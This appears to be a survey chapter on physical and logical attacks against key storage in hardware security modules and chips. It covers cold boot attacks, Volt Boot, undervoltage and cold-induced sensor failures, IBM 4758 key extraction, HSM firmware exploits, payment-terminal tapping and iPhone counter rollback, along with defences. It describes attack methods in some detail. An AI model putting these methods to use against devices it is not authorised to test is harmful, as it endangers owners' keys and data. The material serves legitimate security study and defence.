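Data remanence became widely known through an attack on laptops with no tamper protection. Disk encryption software keeps its key in dynamic RAM while the computer is on. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) showed in *Lest We Remember* that a thief who cuts the power to get past a locked screen can often still recover the key, which people had assumed would be lost. Recovering memory contents this way is called a cold boot attack.

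Researchers filled the memory of several computers with a test pattern, cut the power and compared what was left with the original. When the data has faded completely, about 50% of the bits are wrong, because the rest match by chance. At normal operating temperature, the fastest machine reached that point in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in more than a minute. They then cooled the memory chips of four running machines to about −50 °C, which is possible with an ordinary dusting spray. After a minute without power, at least 99.9% of the bits were still correct on all four. In one module that had spent an hour in liquid nitrogen, fewer than 0.2% of the bits had changed.

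An attacker can then restart the computer with a small program that copies the memory, or move the memory modules to another machine. The team recovered keys from several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. On one laptop, they cut the power for less than a second, without cooling the memory, and recovered the key without errors. BitLocker's basic mode was even more vulnerable because the computer loaded the key into memory automatically when switched on, so a laptop that had been off for a month was just as exposed.

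Their work also undermines the second assumption behind the 20% rule, that the attacker has only the key itself to work from. To save time, encryption software usually expands the key into a longer table, the key schedule, and leaves it in memory. For a 128-bit key in AES, the standard cipher today, the schedule has 1,408 bits, all determined by the original 128. A wrong guess about one key bit conflicts with many other bits in the table. These conflicts are easier to spot because the bits decay in a known direction. In the team's tests, fewer than 0.1% flipped the other way.

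The researchers used the redundancy in the key schedule to reconstruct AES keys in a fraction of a second when 7% of the bits had decayed. When 15% had, they still recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds. Keys for DES, an older cipher that banks used for decades, were even easier to recover, because the DES schedule repeats each key bit about 14 times. The team calculated a better than 98% chance of recovering a DES key when a quarter of the schedule was wrong. A module that stores only the bare key and recomputes the schedule for each use denies the attacker this redundancy but runs more slowly.

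Falcon, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, is also vulnerable to cold boot attacks, as Kaihara, Tibouchi and Abe showed in *FrozenTRU* (2026). They assumed that fewer than 10% of ones had turned to zeros and fewer than 0.1% of zeros to ones, which they describe as easy to achieve. In simulations they recovered complete keys with good probability for every standard key size, and they confirmed the method with cold boot experiments on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They propose storing much less key material in memory, with almost no loss of speed.

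The storage format also matters for other new ciphers. *Cold Boot Attacks on Ring and Module LWE Keys Under the NTT* compares two ways of storing the keys of a related family of encryption schemes. Keys in the plain format are vulnerable only at very low error rates. The alternative format, which programmers often choose for speed, adds structure that an attacker can exploit. The percentage of wrong bits at which a key counts as destroyed therefore depends on how the software stored it.

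### Newer memory, and memory that clears itself

The 2008 experiments used memory that is now long obsolete, and even in those tests the newer machines lost data faster. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, reports tests at 18 to 19 °C on six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules, the two newest generations of PC memory in the study. Most lost their contents within a few seconds, and in all three desktop DDR5 modules, 50% of the bits had changed as soon as the power came back.

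One 4-gigabyte DDR4 module was an exception. After an immediate restart, 0.13% of its bits had changed. After 20 seconds about 6% had, an error rate that Halderman's reconstruction method could handle in a fraction of a second. The data took two minutes to fade completely. An 8-gigabyte module from the same product line lost everything at once, so a buyer can't infer retention time from the brand or the generation, much as Skorobogatov found with static RAM.

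3mdeb ran every test near room temperature, so the results reveal little about an attacker who cools the memory first. It also ran each series only once. The desktop DDR5 result may be due to scrambling. Many memory controllers scramble data before storing it, and one that used a new pattern after each restart would give a reading of 50% even if the cells had kept their charge. 3mdeb had switched off Intel's memory encryption to rule out a similar effect. *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* advises people worried about theft to stay with a computer for two minutes after shutting it down.

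Waiting works only if the owner is there. Otherwise, firmware can clear the memory when the computer starts, but a thief who moves the modules to his own machine never runs that firmware. *CODIC* (2021) proposes dynamic RAM chips that destroy their own contents at power-on, which would protect the module in any machine but requires manufacturers to change the chips. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) shows how to destroy the contents of existing chips quickly, by making them copy meaningless data over as many as 32 rows at a time. This doesn't help if the modules are stolen after a sudden loss of power, because the owner's computer can't issue the copy commands and the thief won't issue them.

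Encrypting everything in main memory is a more general answer. The modules then hold only encrypted data, so cooling them doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, which stays inside the processor. Scrambling is a poor substitute because it is designed partly to improve the electrical signal, and *Dataplant* (2019) describes it as insecure against cold boot attacks. Software can also keep just the disk encryption key out of main memory by storing it in the processor's registers or in its cache, the small, fast memory next to each core. Both memory encryption and this method assume that nobody can preserve the contents of memory inside the processor.

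### Traces of a key that stayed too long

A key held in memory for a long time can leave an imprint in the cells that lasts much longer than the charge. One cause, described in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001), is that fast-moving electrons lodge in a transistor's insulating layer and shift the voltage at which it switches. The two halves of a static RAM cell wear differently depending on the bit it holds, so the cell's timing, electrical behaviour or power-up value can later reveal the bit.

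In the clearest case, somebody powered up the memory of a 1980s hardware security module that had processed customers' PINs and recovered its DES master keys almost intact. The keys' parity bits, which act as a check on the other bits, helped to fill in the few that were missing. Gutmann thought newer memory would need subtler measurements, but he cites tests in which static RAM showed detectable changes after 100 to 500 seconds of stress.

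More recent chips still have the weakness. Hovanes, Zhong and Guin, in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), stored a black and white picture in six commercial chips and held them at 85 °C to speed up ageing. They recovered a trace of the picture after as little as four hours. Their method compares the chip's power-up values before and after ageing, so an attacker would need a reading from before the secret was stored. A supplier could take that reading, but a thief who first sees the device years later could not. They also got a clearer picture by combining several chips that held the same data, but an attacker could use this to recover a key only if many devices shared it.

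Heat speeds up both the wear on a memory cell and its recovery. In the tests Gutmann cites, one measurable effect faded after an hour and a half at 75 °C, three days at 50 °C, almost two months at 20 °C and about three years at 0 °C. A thief who refrigerates a stolen chip can therefore preserve the trace of a key for years after the module has erased it.

Gutmann's remedy, which IBM and Utimaco use, is to invert the stored bits regularly, for instance once a minute. This is practical for a few thousand bits of keys but not for gigabytes of data. Software can do it only while it is running, so a card that relied on its processor to invert the bits would hold the same pattern in the same cells for as long as it was stored unplugged.

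Inverting the stored key also does not protect the circuits that use it. Gutmann calculated that a chip can apply the same key about a million times in one RSA operation, a common public-key calculation. A busy server might apply it trillions of times a day. The repeated currents can slowly move metal atoms in the chip's wiring, and he warned that an attacker might be able to recover the key from this wear. He did not demonstrate such a recovery, but he noted that no device could quickly undo the wear.

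### Keeping on-chip memory powered

Memory inside a processor seemed a safe place for keys because it loses its data so quickly without power. Smaller transistors leak more, and Hoque and colleagues found that of three static RAM chips from the same maker, the one with the smallest transistors lost its data soonest. Mahmod and Hicks, in *SRAM Has No Chill* (2022), tried a cold boot attack on the cache of a Raspberry Pi 4. After an hour in a cooling chamber and a power cut of a few milliseconds, the error rate was about 50% at every temperature from 0 °C down to −40 °C. That is no better than chance, so nothing had survived. They then recovered data from the same processor without cooling it.

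Their attack, Volt Boot, exploits the separate power domains in a modern system-on-chip, which combines processor cores, memory and other components on one piece of silicon. Each domain has its own supply connections, so the chip can adjust the voltage of one part without affecting the others. Mahmod and Hicks connected an external power supply to the domain that feeds the on-chip memory, at that domain's normal voltage, and then cut and restored power to the rest of the device. The processor restarted, but the memory never lost power. They then ran their own software to read what it held.

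With the supply attached, t_fade has no limit, so the attacker can take as long as needed to restart the device. After a brief surge in current, the memory of a Raspberry Pi 4 needed only about 8 milliamps to keep its data. Errors come only from software that overwrites the memory before or after the restart.

| Device and memory | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 and 4, first-level caches, one simple program running | All of the program |
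| Raspberry Pi 3 and 4, vector registers | All contents |
| Raspberry Pi 4 running Linux, 4 KB of data in a 32 KB cache | All of the data |
| Raspberry Pi 4 running Linux, 32 KB of data in a 32 KB cache | 86% to 92% of the data |
| Raspberry Pi 3 and 4, second-level cache | Nothing, because the start-up process overwrites it |
| NXP i.MX535 multimedia chip, 128 KB internal memory | About 95% of the memory, with the rest overwritten at start-up |

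The first two rows matter most for keys, because several published defences against cold boot attacks store keys in these places. One puts them in vector or debug registers, and another locks them into part of the cache so that no other program can displace them. Locking helps the attacker, because the losses in the fourth row occurred when other programs displaced the data.

Unguarded devices are the wider attack surface. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) lists cold boot, Volt Boot and imprinting among the threats to smart-home devices in short-term rentals, where each guest is alone with the devices for days. Such devices can also hold machine-learning models as well as keys. *DeepFreeze* (2021) used a cold boot attack to target a model on a Raspberry Pi.

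Erasing on-chip memory during shutdown doesn't stop Volt Boot, because the sudden power cut also stops the shutdown sequence. Merging the power domains would stop the attack, but would slow the chip and raise its energy use too much. Mahmod and Hicks consider a hardware reset of the memory at every start effective, but they found it uncommon in the devices they examined. Designers leave it out partly because clearing a large memory slows startup, and adding it to chips already in use is impractical.

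In a tamper-responsive module, the attacker would have to get through the membrane to reach a supply connection. If he did attach his own supply, the module's response would short that line to ground and pull down his voltage. An ordinary phone or smart speaker has neither protection.

Such devices can still block any software that the manufacturer has not signed, which leaves the attacker with no program to read the preserved data. Not every device offers this check, and some chips allow direct access to their internal memory through a debugging connection. An attacker may not need to run a program. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes using static side-channel attacks, which detect stored bits through physical effects such as reflected laser light, to read data that extreme cold has preserved in a chip.

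## Cutting power to the erase or stopping the clock that drives it

A module can detect an intrusion at once and keep its key in memory that fades within milliseconds, yet still lose the key to an attacker because the erasure never happens. The attacker can lengthen the action term of the time budget, t_act, by cutting off the energy or clock signal that the erasure needs, or by blocking one of its ordered steps.

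### Smart cards and lock bits in the 1990s

*Tamper Resistance* (1996), by Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, describes early attacks of this kind. Some smart cards stored their data in EEPROM, a permanent memory related to flash. Writing to EEPROM takes a higher voltage than reading it, and early cards couldn't generate that voltage, so the card reader supplied it through a separate contact. Pay-TV companies issued cards that could decode every channel, then broadcast commands that switched off the channels a customer hadn't paid for. Subscribers covered the contact with tape. The card still received the command but lacked the voltage to carry it out, so a subscriber could stop paying and keep watching.

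The PIC16C84, a cheap, popular microcontroller, had a security bit that blocked outsiders from reading its program. Clearing that bit was supposed to erase the memory too, but Anderson and Kuhn reported that an abnormal supply voltage could often clear the bit and leave the memory intact. On the DS5000, a Dallas Semiconductor security processor, a short drop in voltage sometimes released the lock without erasing the secret data.

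On both chips, a voltage fault separated the erase from the unlock, which should have happened together. A safer design erases the data first, checks that it is gone, and only then removes the lock. If the power fails partway through, the chip is still locked and can finish erasing when power returns. The check matters as much as the order. The microcontrollers whose contents Skorobogatov preserved with a negative voltage pulse tried to erase before unlocking, but they unlocked even though the erase had failed.

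The same reasoning applies to a card that counts wrong PINs. If it records a failure only after checking the PIN, a thief can cut the power between the two steps and guess again without using up an attempt. Recording a failed attempt before checking the PIN, and cancelling it if the PIN is correct, prevents this because the failure is already recorded when he cuts the power.

This rule assumes that a locked chip is safe while it still holds its data. Static side-channel attacks, such as reading bits with a laser, undermine that assumption because they bypass the chip's interfaces. An attacker who can use them only has to stop the erasure and keep it stopped.

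### A voltage at which logic stops and memory doesn't

A laser scan takes minutes, but a register, the small memory in which a processor holds the values it is working on, can change millions of times a second. The attacker therefore has to stop the clock to keep the values from changing, and secure chips make that difficult by generating and monitoring their own clock signals.

In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) stopped the clock by rapidly lowering the voltage that supplies a chip's core. They worked on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. Below a certain voltage, a logic gate can't charge the wiring and transistors it drives, so it can't switch. A memory cell only has to hold its own state, which takes less voltage. Between the two limits, the chip's clocks and logic stop, but its registers and static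 RAM keep their data.

The width of this band varies by chip. On AMD's Kintex-7 FPGA, which normally runs at 1 volt, the team used 0.555 volts. On the Artix-7, also from AMD, they took measurements at 0.64 volts, and the chip crashed at about 0.63, so an error of 10 millivolts could have destroyed the data. Microchip's PolarFire hibernated anywhere between about 0.9 and 0.2 volts. A counter on it stopped when the voltage fell and continued from the same number when the voltage returned. Circuits with faster clocks stop at higher voltages, so the attacker also needs a rough idea of the clock speed.

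A chip with too little voltage to drive its output pins looks stopped from outside even if it is still running. The researchers therefore checked with an infrared camera, which can detect the faint glow of switching transistors. A ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches constantly, was visible at 1 volt but not at 0.555 volts. Laser measurements of the circuits that distribute the clock gave the same result.

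In 2013, researchers tried using a laser to read static RAM at low voltage. According to Mitard and colleagues, that attack triggered the chip's low-voltage detectors, which cleared the registers, so a designer could protect the remaining data by encrypting it. The newer attack lowers the voltage too quickly for the chip to clear its registers.

### Alarms without an erasure

The team first tried the attack on two clock sensors that Robert Dumitru and colleagues had designed to stop static side-channel attacks. One uses a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates clock signals in step with a reference and outputs a warning when it loses the reference. The other passes the clock through a chain of small delays and compares the signal at several points. If the clock has stopped, every point has the same value instead of the usual mixture of highs and lows.

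When either sensor raises the alarm, the circuit overwrites the secret with random numbers. Overwriting it with zeros, though simpler, would leak information, because the current drawn would depend on how many ones the key contained. A register accepts a new value only on a clock edge, when the clock signal switches between low and high. The first design takes that edge from the phase-locked loop's output. The second can't rely on a clock, so it creates an edge by delaying the alarm signal.

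Both sensors worked at full voltage. When the team dropped the voltage quickly, extra test circuits showed that the alarm went off in both designs but that no random data reached the register. Two of the sensors' designers, Dumitru and Yuval Yarom, later joined the Chypnosis team.

The voltage sensors built into the chips failed at an earlier stage, because a fast enough drop raised no alarm at all.

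| Chip and sensor | Slow drop | Fast drop |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Kintex-7, on-chip voltage monitor | 400 milliseconds: alarm | 80 microseconds: no alarm |
| Microchip PolarFire, dedicated anti-tamper module | 61.6 milliseconds: alarms that can trigger zeroization | 430 nanoseconds: no alarm, no zeroization |

AMD's monitor can take a million readings per second, so in theory it had time for dozens during an 80-microsecond drop. Mitard and colleagues infer that each reading takes several steps to produce, and that the registers controlling the monitor stop working before a low reading can take effect. AMD's documentation doesn't describe the delay, so this remains an inference.

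The PolarFire result is more troubling because Microchip built that module to resist tampering. The team connected the module's alarms to its fastest erase input and still saw no erasure. When they set the alarms to write to a register instead, no alarm appeared there either.

Such a fast drop requires removing capacitors from the circuit board, because they store charge to smooth the chip's supply and would slow the fall. In *Chypnosis*, the longer version written for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2026) report removing 491.1 microfarads of capacitance from the PolarFire board and leaving about 0.5. With every capacitor in place and the same current draining them, the 430-nanosecond drop would have taken about 0.4 milliseconds. The researchers don't report whether the module would have detected the slower drop.

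They also attacked OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, a small security chip that holds a computer's identity keys and checks its software at start-up. OpenTitan's alert handler collects warnings from sensors and interrupts the processor. If the processor doesn't respond, the handler takes stronger measures. The team bypassed the handler, but they ran the design on a Kintex-7 FPGA with AMD's voltage monitor as the sensor. A manufactured OpenTitan chip has a different supply network and can use different sensors, so the result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the clocked response than of one in the finished product.

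### Reading the frozen bits

Once the chip hibernates, the attacker's own supply keeps the memory powered indefinitely, as in Volt Boot, but here the attacker can read the memory without running software on the chip.

The first of the two reading methods is laser logic state imaging. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so a microscope can scan the transistors from the back of the chip. The attacker adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. Only transistors that are switched on pass the ripple on to the reflected light, so the pattern of bright spots in a memory cell reveals its bit. The ripple has to be small because the Kintex-7 fell out of hibernation and crashed at amplitudes above roughly 25 millivolts.

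The second method, impedance analysis, needs no microscope. The attacker sends radio-frequency signals into the chip's power supply connections and measures the reflections. Each stored bit slightly changes how the supply network reflects certain frequencies. These changes are too small to interpret directly, so the attacker first records them on a chip whose contents he controls.

Both methods defeat masking, the standard protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Masking splits each secret bit into random shares, which the circuit uses without ever explicitly combining them. A key bit of 1 might be stored as the shares 0, 1 and 0, and a moment later as 1, 1 and 1. An attacker who has to average over many moments learns nothing, because the shares keep changing. Stopping the chip holds one set of shares in place long enough for the attacker to read them all.

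In the impedance experiment, Mitard and colleagues attacked an AES circuit on the Artix-7 that split its key into three shares and was protected by a clock sensor. They built statistical profiles from 20,000 measurements, then froze the chip once with an unknown key inside and averaged 400 readings of that frozen state. They recovered every bit of the three shares of the key's first byte, which gave them the byte. The experiment did not cover the other 15 bytes of the 128-bit key. The 2026 version of the paper reports that both methods also extracted secret data from the masked cipher module that OpenTitan uses.

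In the laser test, which was more basic, the team froze a register that had been flipping between 0 and 1 and could tell the two states apart in the images, although less clearly than at full voltage. Scanning one register bit took about 35 minutes. A 128-bit key in three shares fills 384 register bits, so scanning them one after another would take more than nine days, though neighbouring bits may fit into one scan, which would shorten this. Microscope time costs a few hundred dollars an hour, so nine days would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is too much to pay for the key to a single doorbell, but reasonable for a key that the manufacturer has put into every unit it sold.

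### A clear that needs no clock edge

Most registers also have an asynchronous clear, or reset, an input that forces the register to a fixed value immediately, without waiting for the clock. For the 2026 version, the team connected a delay-chain clock sensor to this kind of input and found that this erased the secret before the chip hibernated.

A reset can't write random numbers, so the designer needs another way to hide the key from anyone measuring the current during the erasure. *Chypothermia* describes a version that uses complementary registers, presumably so that the same number of bits change whatever the key was.

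The asynchronous clear still needs energy. The alarm went off in the earlier experiments, so the sensor's gates must keep working for a moment after the clock fails, and the clear has to reach the registers within that moment. The sensor also has to wait before raising the alarm, because a 10-megahertz clock normally stays high for 50 nanoseconds and a sensor that reacted to a shorter pause would wipe the key all the time. The defence therefore removes the clock from the requirements of t_act but leaves less time to finish before the voltage falls too low.

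Both manufacturers responded in September 2025. Microchip's *Chypnosis* (2025) lists the PolarFire SoC as affected, and AMD's *Design Advisory for Kintex 7 Series FPGA and Artix 7 Series FPGA* (2025) names the two families the team had attacked. In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD recommends a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset to customers who consider the attack relevant. It also warns that the attack can work on any chip that doesn't clear its sensitive data when the voltage drops too low. Ruhr University Bochum (2025), where two of the researchers work, presents the fix as suitable for FPGAs already in the field. Owners can load a new circuit into an FPGA, which isn't possible with an ordinary chip.

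The researchers also considered latches that destroy their own contents when the voltage leaves its normal range, without needing a separate sensor. When they wrote, nobody had manufactured and tested one.

### Cold that stops the clock

*Chypothermia* (2026), by a team including several of the same researchers, attacks the remaining part of the defence, the sensor. Phase-locked loops and voltage monitors contain analog circuits tuned for a particular temperature range, while digital logic tolerates much lower temperatures. The team cooled three chips with liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C, and tracked their clocks, sensors and supply voltages.

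| Chip | Temperature at failure | What failed | After warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | About −100 °C | The internal clock, and with it the whole design | The clock stayed stopped |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC | About −150 °C | The sensors gave invalid readings, then the supply sagged and the chip hibernated | Counters resumed where they had stopped, but the sensors stayed broken |
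| AMD Spartan-7 | About −176 °C | The output of the phase-locked loop | Communication with the chip recovered |

The PolarFire put itself into hibernation when it was cooled. The cold made its transistors switch faster and draw more current than the board's voltage regulator could supply, and the core voltage fell below 0.9 volts. The chip stayed in that state for more than five minutes. Afterwards its voltage sensor reported about −4 volts, which is impossible on that supply, and the temperature reading was just as wrong. The high-temperature alarm didn't go off.

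On the UltraScale+, the cold stopped the clock that the temperature monitor ran on, so the monitor kept showing its last reading while the chip continued to cool. The first of Dumitru's sensors uses the phase-locked loop's status signal as its alarm, but on the Spartan-7 that signal didn't indicate that the loop's output had stopped.

A chip cools gradually, so a working temperature alarm would go off long before the chip reached −100 °C. Many devices have no such alarm, or can't use a strict one. A drone that may have to fly over the Arctic, for example, shouldn't wipe itself at −40 °C, which is ordinary weather there. The team therefore tried a second attack, which uses mild cold within the permitted range to slow the clock sensor.

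In the most modern chips, logic gets slower as it cools, because transistors become harder to switch on. The clock sensor is a chain of logic gates, so cold delays its alarm. The team put a slightly cut-down version of OpenTitan on the Spartan-7 and added the delay-chain sensor and asynchronous clear that had defeated Chypnosis. They also added a temperature alarm that would trigger an erasure within four clock cycles at −40 °C. At room temperature, a rapid voltage drop set off the clock sensor, and the chip wiped its AES key. In a chamber at −36 °C, the same drop triggered no alarm, and the key survived. The chip's own temperature sensor read −29 °C, 11 degrees above the alarm threshold.

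The researchers confirmed that the key had survived by waking the chip and reading the registers with the clock running. They didn't image the chip with a laser at low voltage, so their experiment shows only that the erasure failed. The evidence that an attacker could then steal the key comes from the earlier work. The effect of cooling also depends on the chip and the circuit's layout. The PolarFire's logic became faster as it cooled, down to about −125 °C, so an attacker might have to heat it instead. On AMD's 7-series chips, which include the Spartan-7, some circuits speed up in the cold and others slow down, depending on where the design software places them and how it connects them.

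The proposed remedy is to keep the sensor warm. The team surrounded it with 1,500 small ring oscillators, used only as heaters, and switched them on whenever the chip's temperature fell to −29 °C. With the chamber still at −36 °C, the heaters warmed the chip by 6.5 degrees, to about −22.5 °C, which was enough for the sensor to trigger the erasure in time again.

The heater raised the core's power consumption from about 30 to 323 milliwatts. A board with mains power can supply that, but a 3-volt battery with a capacity of 1,000 milliamp-hours, the size considered earlier for a module that has to last five years, would run out in about nine hours. The heater also depends on the chip's temperature sensor, which the team's own liquid nitrogen tests had disabled, so it protects only against mild cold.

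### What the attacker has to reach first

All of these experiments used bare circuit boards on a bench. Mitard and colleagues chose their AMD boards partly because they gave direct access to the core supply and had no smoothing capacitors on it. *Chypothermia* describes removing about 99% of the capacitance from the Spartan-7 board and disconnecting the regulator to supply the voltage externally. Laser imaging also needs a clear view of the back of the silicon, and the attacker has to know which registers hold the key.

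All the chips tested were FPGAs or contained one. The researchers argue that chips with only fixed circuits share the underlying weaknesses, because their clock generators and sensors are similar and cold slows their logic too. This is plausible and consistent with AMD's warning about other chips, but neither paper tested it.

An attacker would normally solder with the power off, which erases any key held only in volatile memory on the same supply. The method therefore suits devices that store a key permanently and load it into registers each time they start, such as a chip that decrypts its own firmware. The attacker can prepare the board while it is off, then switch it on and freeze it once the key has loaded.

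In a tamper-responsive module, an intact mesh would block most of the access these attacks need, because the supply line, the capacitors and the back of the chip all lie behind it. The papers on both attacks recommend tamper-sensing enclosures for that reason. The erasure that the mesh triggers must still work if an attacker cuts the power or stops the clock. The 4758's erasing circuit works without the main processor, so stopping that processor's clock doesn't interrupt it.

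Impedance analysis is harder to rule out, because it works through the power supply and every module has a power connection that leads outside. In the experiments, however, the instrument was connected directly to the core supply. From outside a module, the signal would first have to pass through the internal regulators and capacitors, which are meant to block such disturbances, and neither paper tested whether it could.

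Owners can change the 4758's battery, so the line that feeds its alarm circuit has to cross the membrane. An attacker could try suddenly lowering the voltage on that line without cutting anything. The circuit needs no clock, but its transistors must still be able to switch, and the Chypnosis experiments did not include a circuit of this kind. A designer can protect the circuit with a small capacitor inside the membrane that feeds only that circuit. While its voltage falls by 1 volt, a 10-microfarad capacitor can supply 23 millionths of an ampere for about 0.4 seconds, a hundred times as long as the 4 milliseconds that Utimaco allows for zeroization.

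Cold passes through a mesh without breaking it, but a module in a computer room can have a much stricter temperature limit than a drone. Utimaco's CryptoServer erases its keys at −10 °C. The delay sensor on the Spartan-7 still worked when the heated chip was at −22.5 °C, so a −10 °C limit would have prevented the combined attack, at least on that chip.

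## Attacks that trigger no erase, and attackers who hold a copy

Faster erasure doesn't help against an attacker who extracts the secret by a route that no sensor monitors, because the erasure never starts. It also doesn't help against one who copied the data before the device detected tampering, because he can restore the copy after every erasure.

### Extracting keys through permitted commands

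An HSM has to obey commands to be useful. The IBM 4758 cards in banks ran software called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which created keys, encrypted data with them and moved keys between sites in encrypted form. Its rules were meant to stop any single employee from learning a key. In 2001 the University of Cambridge page on the card's defences listed no known physical attack on it. That year Clayton and Bond, two researchers at the same university, extracted the card's keys without a physical attack, as they describe in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*.

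Banks load an important key in parts. Two or three security officers each type in one part, and the card combines them with XOR, an operation that outputs a 1 wherever two bits differ. An officer who knows only his part knows nothing about the finished key, but if he flips a bit in his part, the same bit flips in the finished key. He can therefore create a series of keys that he doesn't know but whose differences he chooses.

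Clayton and Bond made 16,384 related keys this way and had the card encrypt the same block of zeros under each one. The card allowed this because an encrypted block of zeros reveals nothing by itself. Outside the card, they encrypted the same block under one trial key after another until a result matched any of the card's 16,384 results. The match gave them one key, and they worked out the others from the known differences between the keys.

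The keys belonged to the DES cipher, which has 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16. Their search machine was a $995 off-the-shelf circuit board that tested 33.33 million keys per second, so trying every key would have taken about 69 years. With 16,384 acceptable answers, the average wait was only

2^56 / (16,384 × 33.33 million) ≈ 132,000 seconds ≈ 37 hours.

Half of all such searches end within about 25 hours, because a few long ones pull up the average.

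The first search found only a data key, which the CCA didn't allow to export other keys. A second search had to find an exporter key, which the card uses to encrypt other keys before they leave. The valuable keys used triple DES, which encrypts with one half of a double-length key, decrypts with the other half and encrypts with the first half again. If the halves are identical, two of the three steps cancel out, leaving single DES. The CCA blocked the export of a triple DES key under such a weak key, but it let users swap halves between keys. Clayton and Bond could therefore build an exporter key that passed the card's check but took no more work to find than a single DES key.

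Each of the four searches they ran in 2001 took between 5 and 22 hours. The two searches in the first complete attack took 27 hours in total, instead of the 50 they had expected. According to the University of Cambridge summary, the attacker also needed about 20 minutes alone with the card and one employee's permission to combine key parts. With the key they were after, an attacker could calculate any customer's PIN from the account number on the customer's bank card.

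The attacker still had to hurry, because the bank's auditors normally made their first check within three days. Bond's earlier, theoretical version of the attack needed three sessions at the card, with a week to a month of searching between them. The two researchers rearranged it to collect all the data in one session and do the searching afterwards. They also explain that an insider might attack the card rather than try to change his bank balance because it is much harder to audit for someone reading data than for someone altering it.

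IBM warned its customers in November 2001 and released corrected software in February 2002. In the new version, the person who checks a loaded key can no longer modify it, and the card no longer exports a full-strength key under a key with identical halves. A bank that wants the update for other reasons can switch these fixes off. While analysing the attack, IBM found that the old code had already allowed such exports, in violation of its specification, so the attack had not needed the trick with the halves.

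### Running code inside the module

The CCA attack used commands that worked as specified. An attacker can also exploit a programming error to run his own code behind the sensors. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how the security team at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, did this to an HSM that plugs into a server. The team assumed that the attacker already controlled the server but had no password for the HSM.

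The team sent the module randomly altered versions of legitimate requests, using only the kinds it accepts before anyone logs in, and found 14 flaws in how it handled memory. One flaw let them run code on the module and make it accept any login. They then read out its entire flash memory. The module had encrypted its secrets under a single key kept in a separate component, the same arrangement that makes erasure fast, but code running inside the module could fetch that key too.

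Ledger didn't name the product. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, identifies it as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. Its maker, Gemalto, had confirmed this. The module held a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate.

Gemalto released new firmware that fixed the flaws, which protects modules that haven't been attacked yet but can't be relied on to clean a compromised one. The researchers had also found a way to bypass the firmware signature check and used it to install a back door that survived later updates and made newly generated keys predictable. CERT-EU considered it plausible that modules in critical infrastructure already contained similar back doors. An owner who suspects such an intrusion would have to replace both the module and its keys, but there would be no broken mesh or erased memory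 to alert him.

### A wire outside the mesh

Payment terminals have the same problem, here with a physical attack. A terminal protects its own keys, which secure messages to the bank, but customers' PINs and card details also pass through it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used terminals in the UK, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found that they protected their keys fairly well but not the customers' data.

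The Ingenico had a switch to detect someone opening the case, four contacts to detect removal of the keypad panel, and a mesh that filled a whole layer of the circuit board to detect drilling from behind. A second, coarser mesh surrounded the processor. None of these protected the line between the terminal and the chip on the customer's card. The card sent its details over this line, including a copy of the data on its magnetic strip, and the terminal sent back the PIN for the card to check. In the UK both travelled unencrypted. A criminal who recorded them could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash wherever cash machines still accepted magnetic strips.

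The researchers needed only a bent paperclip to reach the line in the Ingenico, through a compartment meant for optional expansion cards. They used a needle on the Dione, which had no sensors against drilling from the rear. They bought both models online for less than $20 each. For a BBC television programme, they tapped a terminal in a London shop and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

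Both terminals had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a terminal to meet one of several criteria. These included that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of the criteria.

More sensors would not have helped much, because a good probe hardly disturbs the signal it reads. Drimer and colleagues also proposed, but did not build, a thin circuit that would sit in the card slot between the reader and the card, outside every sensor. They therefore recommended making the recorded data useless:

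- The terminal can encrypt the PIN before sending it to the card. This needs a more expensive card. In 8 of the 15 cards they examined, the list of supported PIN methods carried no signature, so a device on the line could alter the list and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted anyway.
- The bank can store a different check value in the chip's copy of the magnetic strip, so that a strip made from the chip's data fails the bank's check. Visa had proposed this in 2002.

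The banks' and makers' response was weak. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the same three researchers report that nobody was going to withdraw the terminals, and that APACS, the UK banks' trade association, would not revoke the Ingenico's certificate. Ingenico didn't answer their questions. APACS said that every card issued since January 2008 had the new check value, but the researchers found some without it when they tested cards in February.

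An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the individual parts of a similar product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how their part fitted into the whole. The core specification for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing. The researchers wanted a short public document that names each secret, every boundary it crosses, and the mechanism that protects it at each crossing. Such a list for these terminals would have shown that no mechanism protected the card line.

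### Restoring the counter on an iPhone

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state to undo an erasure or a failed attempt. Its best-known target is the iPhone 5c, because the FBI could not unlock one it had recovered from a terrorism suspect. In March 2016 the FBI's director said that copying the phone's flash memory to get in didn't work. Later that year, Skorobogatov (2016) showed in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* that it did work, using parts that cost less than $100.

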